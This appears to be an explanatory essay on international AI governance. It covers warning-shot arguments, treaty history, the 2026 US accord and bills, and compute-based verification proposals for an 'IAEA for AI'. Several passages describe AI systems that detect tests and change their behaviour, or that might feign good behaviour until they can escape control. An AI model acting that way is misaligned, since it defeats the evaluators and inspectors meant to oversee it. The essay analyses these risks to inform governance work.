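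He also thinks treaties are too slow, because politicians keep finding new reasons to care about AI and reopening what their officials have settled. He gives the example of the EU's AI Act, which began as technical consumer regulation. When AI became economically important, heads of government took an interest, and the law nearly failed. Treaty negotiations that began with fake videos and moved on to military advantage would have the same trouble.

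Leicht therefore expects governments to make narrow agreements in a hurry, in response to particular problems. They might act together if, for example, terrorists used AI to design a disease or a race between countries became too expensive. Like Chatham House, he wants experts to have simple proposals ready.

Leicht's historical examples partly undermine the idea that governments need a disaster to agree on rules. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the leading naval powers limited their battleships. Leicht points out that the naval race was still going on four years after the First World War ended. It stopped because Britain could no longer afford it and the United States had little need for more ships. So rivals can agree to limit weapons simply to save money. But Japan gave notice in 1934 that it was leaving the treaty, which expired two years later.

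The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is an even stranger example of reacting to events, since it was meant to stop Iran from getting a bomb. Leicht concedes that the deal was preventive, but calls it reactive because everyone already understood how dangerous nuclear weapons were. By that definition, a treaty to prevent an AI disaster could also be reactive, as long as governments understood the danger when they signed it.

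The Iran deal also relied on the IAEA's inspectors, whom governments had supported for half a century. The deal could be narrow and fairly quick to carry out only because that broader institution already existed. AI has no comparable institution, which is a good reason to doubt that last-minute deals will be enough.

### What governments and companies had agreed by December 2026

The UN has done the most to bring every country into the discussion. Its General Assembly agreed by consensus to create a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue. In a preliminary report released when the Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026, the panel warned that safeguards were not keeping up with what AI could do (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all*, 2026). The panel's 40 experts finished the report in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building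 inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026).

More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 countries attended the two-day meeting, which ended with calls for cooperation but no binding commitments. The next is due in New York in May 2027. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) reviewed governments' statements and found very little about where countries could discuss AI as a threat to peace and security. It suggests that commitments are most likely on wider access to the technology. Similarly, when the IAEA was founded, countries that wanted reactors had more to gain from cooperation than from inspections.

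Governments have agreed more easily on the business side of AI. The *Pax Silica Declaration*, from a US-led group, is about securing supplies of minerals, energy and chips. The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* promotes innovation and infrastructure.

Two other texts are international and binding. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires developers of the most capable models, including those based outside the EU, to assess severe risks and report serious incidents. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with many members outside the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature the same year. The treaty binds countries that ratify it, but it excludes national defence and gives governments much freedom in how they deal with private companies.

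A series of incidents in the summer of 2026 changed the debate in the United States. The best known was an autonomous hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI now faces a class-action lawsuit over the hack. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other campaign groups told Senate leaders that these incidents called for binding standards, because companies decide how far their voluntary promises go.

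On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) made another voluntary promise by signing an accord with President Trump. They agreed to monitor their models, submit to outside audits and have a committee of each company's board review the results. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House had announced no means of enforcing the commitments, which Trump called "morally binding".

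Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

The companies have since accepted some deadlines. By 31 December they are to form internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and explain how they will stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold their first board reviews by then (The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The American nuclear industry's self-inspection after Three Mile Island worked fairly well, but a federal regulator that could close plants backed it up.

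Congress has many AI proposals but has passed none of the main ones. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The three bills now getting the most attention, compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), cover the most advanced models. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

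The FRONTIER Act is the mildest of these bills. Republicans and Democrats introduced the original version in July. It included audits, incident reports and uniform national rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The revised version has lost the formal support of its Republican sponsor, sets no binding federal safety standards and leaves stronger state laws in place. Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues say would formalise what the Trump administration is already doing.

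The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline in November (Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models even before the companies used them internally. The government could also limit how fast a developer's models improve. Emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months.

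| Measure | Where it applies | Binding? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Worldwide | No | Nobody, since there are no commitments to check |
| White House accord | Six American companies | No | Auditors hired by the companies |
| EU AI Act | EU market | Yes | EU and national regulators |
| Council of Europe treaty | Countries that ratify it | Yes | Mainly the governments themselves, through reports |
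| FRONTIER and MONITOR bills | United States | Only if passed | Independent evaluators |
| SAFE AI draft | United States | Only if passed | Government evaluators |

The EU's AI Act is the clearest evidence that governments can adopt binding rules for advanced AI without a disaster. But EU members already had institutions that could make law for all of them, and most leading models are developed outside the EU.

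The American record suggests that fairly small incidents can prompt politicians to act. Within about three months, the summer's hacks and warnings helped produce an accord and several serious bills, but no law yet. Trump opposes legislation, and any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced, though the Democrats who take control then are keener on regulation.

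None of the measures in the table would let an outside body inspect the most advanced models in both the United States and China. It is still plausible that governments need a disaster before they will agree to that. It is too early to say more, since governments took nine years to get from Ireland's 1959 proposal to the NPT, and most politicians have paid close attention to advanced AI for less than a year.

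Leicht's forecast has held up well so far, because the new American interest in AI safety has led almost entirely to domestic measures. But a domestic law could change what the United States wants from other countries. DuPont and other American chemical companies came to support the ozone treaty partly because they expected strict rules at home and did not want foreign competitors to escape them. If Congress passes something like the SAFE AI Act, American AI companies may start asking for the same rules in China.

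## Could an AI catastrophe teach its lesson in time?

The people who learned from the Second World War had advantages that the survivors of an AI catastrophe might lack. The American, British and Soviet governments survived the war and could act on what they had learned. Hardly anyone doubted who had started it. Governments also had time to agree on nuclear controls. The IAEA opened twelve years after Hiroshima, and the NPT took effect thirteen years after that. The superpowers built thousands of bombs in the meantime, but neither used one in war after 1945.

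If an AI disaster killed everyone, nobody would be left to learn from it. Survivors of a smaller disaster might disagree about its cause or run out of time to negotiate.

### Bostrom and Ord on trial and error

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that people can't deal with existential risks by trial and error. He defined these as risks of something that would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically limit what it could become.

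People have learned to manage most dangers by suffering harm, changing something and trying again. Bostrom's examples include poisonous foods, car accidents, epidemics, Chernobyl and both world wars. He calls even the worst of these "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life", because humanity recovered from them. Nobody recovers from an existential disaster, so people have to foresee and pay to prevent one before anything like it has happened. Bostrom expects countries to spend too little on prevention, because each benefits even if others pay.

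In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord sets an even harder task. He thinks humanity needs institutions that will prevent such a disaster for its entire future, since one failure is enough. Even a risk of one in a thousand each year leaves only about a 37% chance of getting through a thousand years without one.

Ord's opening example is the Soviet submarine B-59. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, an American warship dropped small depth charges to force it to the surface. The crew had no radio contact, it was at least 45°C inside and some of the men had fainted. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun and ordered the crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo. The political officer agreed, which would have been enough to fire it on any of the three other submarines sent to Cuba. But Vasili Arkhipov, who commanded the whole flotilla, happened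 to be on board and refused.

The recollections behind this story don't entirely agree, but something close to it probably happened. Governments learned nothing from the warning at the time because the story came out only decades later. AI companies may have similar reasons to keep quiet about their near misses. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American research group, wants somebody to watch for them, and its *Q&A* (2026) describes a framework for tracking signs that people are losing control of AI systems and reporting those signs to policymakers.

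Bostrom's argument is sound, but it only rules out learning from the existential disaster itself. People can still learn from smaller accidents, experiments and calculation. Before the first atomic test in 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They understood nuclear reactions fairly well, so they could calculate the risk beforehand, and they concluded that the atmosphere would not ignite. Researchers have no theory of AI that lets them calculate what a much more capable system will do.

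Foresight may not be enough either. Bostrom points out that people predicted the nuclear arms race and it happened anyway. Governments also face a timing problem, which the British scholar David Collingridge described and *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains. When a technology is new, nobody knows its harms well enough to regulate it properly. By the time the harms are clear, people have built businesses and habits around it, and it is much harder to change.

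### Will smaller disasters come first?

Many people who hope for a warning shot accept Bostrom's logic. They expect something smaller to go wrong first, and governments to learn from it. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that an incident makes the politics easier, because campaigners can ask governments to respond to "demonstrated failures" instead of a forecast. Small errors can also reveal dangers nobody had thought of, and governments would lose this information if they allowed no risk at all.

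The optimists are clearly right that smaller cases of deliberate misuse come first. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, an essay that supports the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's call for a halt to more capable AI, lists several. In 2025 Anthropic disrupted a hacking campaign in which its own model did most of the work. In another case, attackers used AI agents to break into nine Mexican government agencies.

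Smaller disasters are less certain to come first if the danger is an AI system that escapes human control. A clumsy system might try to escape and fail, which would be a useful warning. But a system that could plan well might behave until it was able to succeed. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, notes that recent models can detect when someone is testing them and adjust their behaviour. This makes good test results less reassuring, though it doesn't show that the models are hiding a plan.

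*Warning shots* argues that a single incident could kill everyone, with no guarantee of a smaller one beforehand. *Won’t we just muddle through, like always?*, part of the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also holds that early errors would leave no survivors. Both forecasts could be wrong. If AI systems improve gradually and many companies use them, some will probably fail in public before any can overpower humanity. But the world may get no useful warning if one system improves very quickly inside one company.

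Governments may mishandle even a smaller disaster that comes first. According to Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020), Ord said in March 2020 that COVID-19 was not a plausible threat to humanity's existence, yet countries had fumbled their response. Companies might react faster than governments. One reader's comment on So8res's pessimistic post suggested that a warning might persuade the leading AI companies to slow down on their own, which could gain a couple of years.

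### How much time would there be?

A simple model shows how the timing matters. Suppose that warning shots come at random, at an average rate of *a* per year, and irrecoverable disasters at a rate of *b* per year. After the first warning, governments take *L* years to put new rules into effect, and there is a probability *s* that the warning leads to adequate rules. The chance of having adequate rules in time after that first warning is then

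chance of being in time = s × a/(a + b) × e^(−bL)

The fraction a/(a + b) is the chance that a warning comes before an irrecoverable disaster. The last term, e^(−bL), is the chance of getting through the *L* years of reform without such a disaster.

Nobody knows the real rates, so these numbers are only an illustration. If *a* is 0.2, or one warning every five years on average, and *b* is 0.05, or one irrecoverable disaster every 20 years on average, the chance that a warning comes first is 80%. If reform then takes 12 years, as it did from Hiroshima to the IAEA, the chance of avoiding a disaster during those years is 55%, and the chance that a warning comes first and reform is finished in time is 44%. If reform takes five months, as the Chernobyl conventions did, that combined chance is 78%. If only half of warnings lead to adequate rules (*s* = 0.5), the combined chances fall to 22% and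 39%.

The results depend heavily on *b*. The table keeps *a* at 0.2 and leaves out *s*.

| Irrecoverable disasters per year (*b*) | Reform takes 12 years | Reform takes five months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.78 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.46 |

The speed of reform matters little if irrecoverable disasters are rare. If they are as common as warnings, a reform that takes 12 years has almost no chance of coming in time. Even instant reform would be too late in half of cases, because the irrecoverable disaster would come first. Preparing treaties in advance, as Chatham House recommends, could therefore help only if a warning comes first.

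The model's worst fault is probably that it treats *s* and *L* as separate. The Chernobyl conventions took five months partly because they required so little of governments. Rules that stopped the most powerful countries from building something they wanted would take longer. When the IAEA was founded, 12 years after Hiroshima, it could inspect very little. If we count to the start of the NPT instead, 25 years after Hiroshima, the figure falls from 0.44 to 0.23.

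The model also keeps the risks constant. As AI systems become more capable, *b* may rise during the talks, or fall if researchers learn to control them. A temporary halt would help too. If governments halved the risk during 12 years of talks, the 0.44 would rise to 0.59, the same increase as from halving the length of the talks.

Finally, the formula counts only the first warning. If every warning had an independent 50% chance of leading to adequate rules, the chance of a successful warning before an irrecoverable disaster would be 67%, compared with 40% for the first warning alone. But the chances wouldn't be independent, since a government that ignored one warning would probably be more likely to ignore the next. The formula also leaves out rules that governments might adopt without any warning.

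### How a disaster could teach the wrong lesson

People may also learn the wrong thing from a warning. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* argues that an event has to meet many conditions to be useful. It has to happen early enough and be sudden, vivid and surprising. People have to blame AI for it and then want less AI, not more. Somebody also needs to have a suitable policy ready.

A pandemic started with the help of AI would be terrifying, but people might not be able to tell that AI was partly to blame. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and an engineered virus might carry no sign that AI had helped to design it. An AI company's records could show what its customers had asked, but the company might not have kept them, and a careful attacker could split the work among several accounts or run a model on a private computer. Doctors would also be using AI to look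 for a cure, so the public might well want more of it.

Even if investigators proved that AI was involved, politicians could blame the person who used it, often fairly. But if they stopped there, the same tools would remain available to the next attacker. If the attacker worked for a hostile government, the public would direct most of its anger at that government, and few politicians would call for limits on their own country's AI during a confrontation.

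A government might also write a rule that fits only the last disaster. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, airlines fitted stronger cockpit doors to keep hijackers out. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot used one to lock out his captain and crashed the plane, killing all 150 people on board. The doors may still have been worth having, but a remedy for one disaster can make another easier. After a chemical attack, companies might remove chemistry from their models and do nothing about hacking, or about AI systems that resist control.

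The most dangerous lesson would be that a country needs to build advanced AI faster. Stalin drew this kind of conclusion from Hiroshima. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* describes a scenario in which AI writes such good drone software that one drone could defeat ten of the previous generation. Countries that had fallen behind would be frightened, but they would probably spend more on military AI. Companies can make a similar argument about hacking. After the 2025 attack, Anthropic said that the abilities that made its model useful to hackers also made it crucial for defence. This is true but incomplete, and its truth is partly why it is a persuasive reason to keep developing such models.

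People can also get used to a danger that grows slowly. In April 2026, Ukraine captured a Russian position using only unmanned machines. Thirty years ago this would have seemed like science fiction, but it followed years of gradual progress, and the press treated it as defence-industry news.

An attack that disrupts daily life may get more attention than a technically impressive one. In 2015 hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside cybersecurity remember it. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, but not the pipeline's controls. The company shut the pipeline down anyway, drivers queued for petrol, and the White House got involved.

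The essay's standard is rather strict because its authors already want a halt and count a warning as successful only if it leads to one. A government that improved its vaccines after a pandemic, or repaired its software after a hack, would still have learned something useful, but neither response would make an uncontrollable AI system less likely.

*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* adds that people recognise an event as a warning only if they already have some idea of what it means. This seems right, and is one reason to explain the danger before anything happens. Some campaigners think there have been enough warnings already. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urged governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning. The next day, in *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) responded for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns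 against the race to build superintelligence. He welcomed world leaders' calls at the UN to rein it in, but said the situation was urgent enough to need practical solutions.

### Proposals for an "IAEA for AI"

The most familiar practical solution is an international agency modelled on the IAEA, an idea that the leaders of OpenAI and the UN secretary-general both raised in 2023. *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026) argues more generally that the world has governed nuclear weapons and infectious diseases and must now do the same for AI. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü used to run the agency that inspects chemical weapons.

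In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield gives a more detailed design. His agency would set safety standards, check that countries and companies follow them, and share the benefits of AI. Sharing the benefits would give countries without leading AI companies a reason to join, much as the promise of reactors encouraged countries to join the IAEA.

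The agency would grow in stages. National institutes would test new models, share their results and agree on testing methods. Governments would turn these methods into common standards at regular summits. The agency would then compare companies' published promises with their conduct and monitor some data centres remotely. It would send inspectors only in the final stage. Belfield notes that the IAEA also started small, with rules that covered only research reactors and small power reactors.

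A second agreement would give the agency some power by letting countries import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified their national rules. A country that refused would find it hard to train a leading model. This could work well against a country that buys its chips abroad, but not against the United States, which controls much of the supply. It would work less well against China if China made more of its own chips.

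Belfield says that building these institutions may take years or decades. That timeline is realistic, but it is also dangerous if the timing model's assumptions hold, so the early stages would have to be useful on their own. Belfield's plan also builds partly on a US executive order that required companies to report their largest training runs, and that order is no longer in force.

### What could inspectors count?

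Belfield's agency would mainly monitor computing power. A company trains a model by running thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Regulators measure this work in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. The plan concentrates on training runs of more than 10^26 operations.

An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, does roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in practice. At that rate, 29,000 chips could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 100 days. If a country had a million of these chips and could not account for 3% of them, the missing 30,000 would be enough to do such a run in secret.

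Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem at large plutonium plants, where a small percentage error can hide enough material for several bombs. But chips are easier to count than liquids and powders. Each chip could have its own number in an international register, and owners could report every sale. Inspectors could then visit data centres at random to check that the chips were there. A register would be much easier to start now than after a disaster, when officials would have to find all the chips that companies had already sold.

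Inspectors would also want to know what the chips were doing. Belfield describes a proposal to send a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips. If a chip doesn't answer in time, it may be busy with an unreported training run. Inspectors would learn only whether the chip is busy, not what it is working on. This could make checks more acceptable to China, which does not want outsiders to see its models.

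Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, go further and propose a "pause button" that would stop any training run above an agreed size. They draw mainly on ideas from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for verifying international agreements. Manufacturers could build chips that stop after a set number of operations, need regular licence renewals to keep working, or connect at full speed only to a small fixed group of other chips. Governments would also license buyers and limit production. Al Ramiah and colleagues admit that some of these measures, particularly the changes to the chips, are not ready to use.

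Better training methods would gradually weaken any fixed limit. If the computing needed to reach a given level of ability halved every eight months, then after four years a company could do with 10^26 operations what used to take 64 times as many. To keep the limit equally strict, regulators would have to cut it to about 1.6 × 10^24, less than a tenth of what Belfield says OpenAI used to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel revise the limit whenever a model reaches the same test scores with less computing. But a lower limit would affect more companies and universities, and inspectors would have to watch more chips.

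A long pause would therefore need more than a cap on computing. *AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean and colleagues, 2026) describes a future in which humanity delays superintelligence until 2040. In this scenario, all AI research is public, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Governments can destroy one another's computing centres, an arrangement that resembles nuclear deterrence. The plan has detailed supplements on verification and secret projects, but it would need the United States and China to maintain a deal for well over a decade.

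### How do chips and models differ from plutonium?

| | Plutonium | Advanced AI chips | A trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can make it? | Countries with a reactor and a plant to process the fuel | Only one to three companies at many stages of production | Companies with enough chips, and more of them as methods improve |
| Can others copy it? | No | Only with very advanced factories | Yes, at almost no cost |
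| How can inspectors find it? | Radiation, chemical traces and weighing | Registers, electricity use and visits | With great difficulty, since it is a computer file |
| Does it have other uses? | A few | Very many | Very many |

Fewer companies make AI chips than make nuclear technology, so chips are easier to control in that respect. Belfield reports that each of the sensitive goods that nuclear suppliers restrict has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many stages of AI chip production depend on one to three companies. But chips give off no radiation, so a hidden store of them is harder to detect than a store of plutonium.

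The trained model is the hardest part to control. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, and nobody can recall every copy. Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training it. Someone who copies a model already has the finished product, whereas a government that steals a nuclear bomb design still needs plutonium or enriched uranium.

Inspecting an AI model also differs from weighing plutonium, because a model that detects a test may behave differently during it. Rost argues that full access to the weights and training records doesn't solve this. Inspectors could confirm that a company had trained only the models it declared and still not know whether those models were safe.

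### What critics and defenders say

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most of those discussing an "IAEA for AI" stressed its limits. They noted that the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its rules, that software is hard to monitor and that AI changes faster than institutions do. Private companies also play a much larger part in AI than they did in the early nuclear programmes. Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy thinks such an agency is unlikely because the spread of AI is so hard to control, according to Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026).

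After Hiroshima, American and Soviet leaders agreed that the bomb was terrible, but each concluded that their own country needed it. Several critics overstate that agreement when they contrast it with governments' disagreement about the dangers of AI.

Belfield responds to the disagreement about risk by arguing that tests will show how dangerous each new model is. Tests work for some risks, such as help with making biological weapons, but less well when a model recognises that it is being tested. Belfield answers the complaint that AI is intangible by saying that training a leading model takes enormous buildings and a great deal of electricity. This is a good answer as long as leading models need so much computing, but Belfield accepts that the plans would be much less attractive if better methods, or training spread across many small sites, changed that. Belfield also defends the IAEA's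 record, and the evidence on nuclear inspections mostly supports this.

The IAEA has succeeded by inspecting countries without nuclear weapons, since the NPT exempts the nuclear powers it recognises. An AI agency would have to begin with the United States and China, because they have the most advanced models. Its closest nuclear equivalent would be an agency that inspected American and Soviet bomb factories, which is what negotiators failed to create in 1946.

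Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even if nobody copies the IAEA, because it shows which methods are unlikely to work, and because the 1946 plans make similarly ambitious proposals for AI easier to discuss. In one of the works in the review, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. The United States and China have no such shared understanding about AI.

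Other researchers in Hatz's review draw on arms control between rivals. Baker studied how the superpowers verified their agreements and concluded that checking AI might be no harder, provided that inspectors concentrate on chips and governments develop the methods in advance. Hickey took from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles the lesson that inspectors need a way to distinguish what is banned from what is allowed. Inspectors could partly do this for missiles by measuring them. A data centre training a forbidden model can look much the same from outside as one answering customers' questions, so engineers would have to build a way to tell them apart into the chips or the software.
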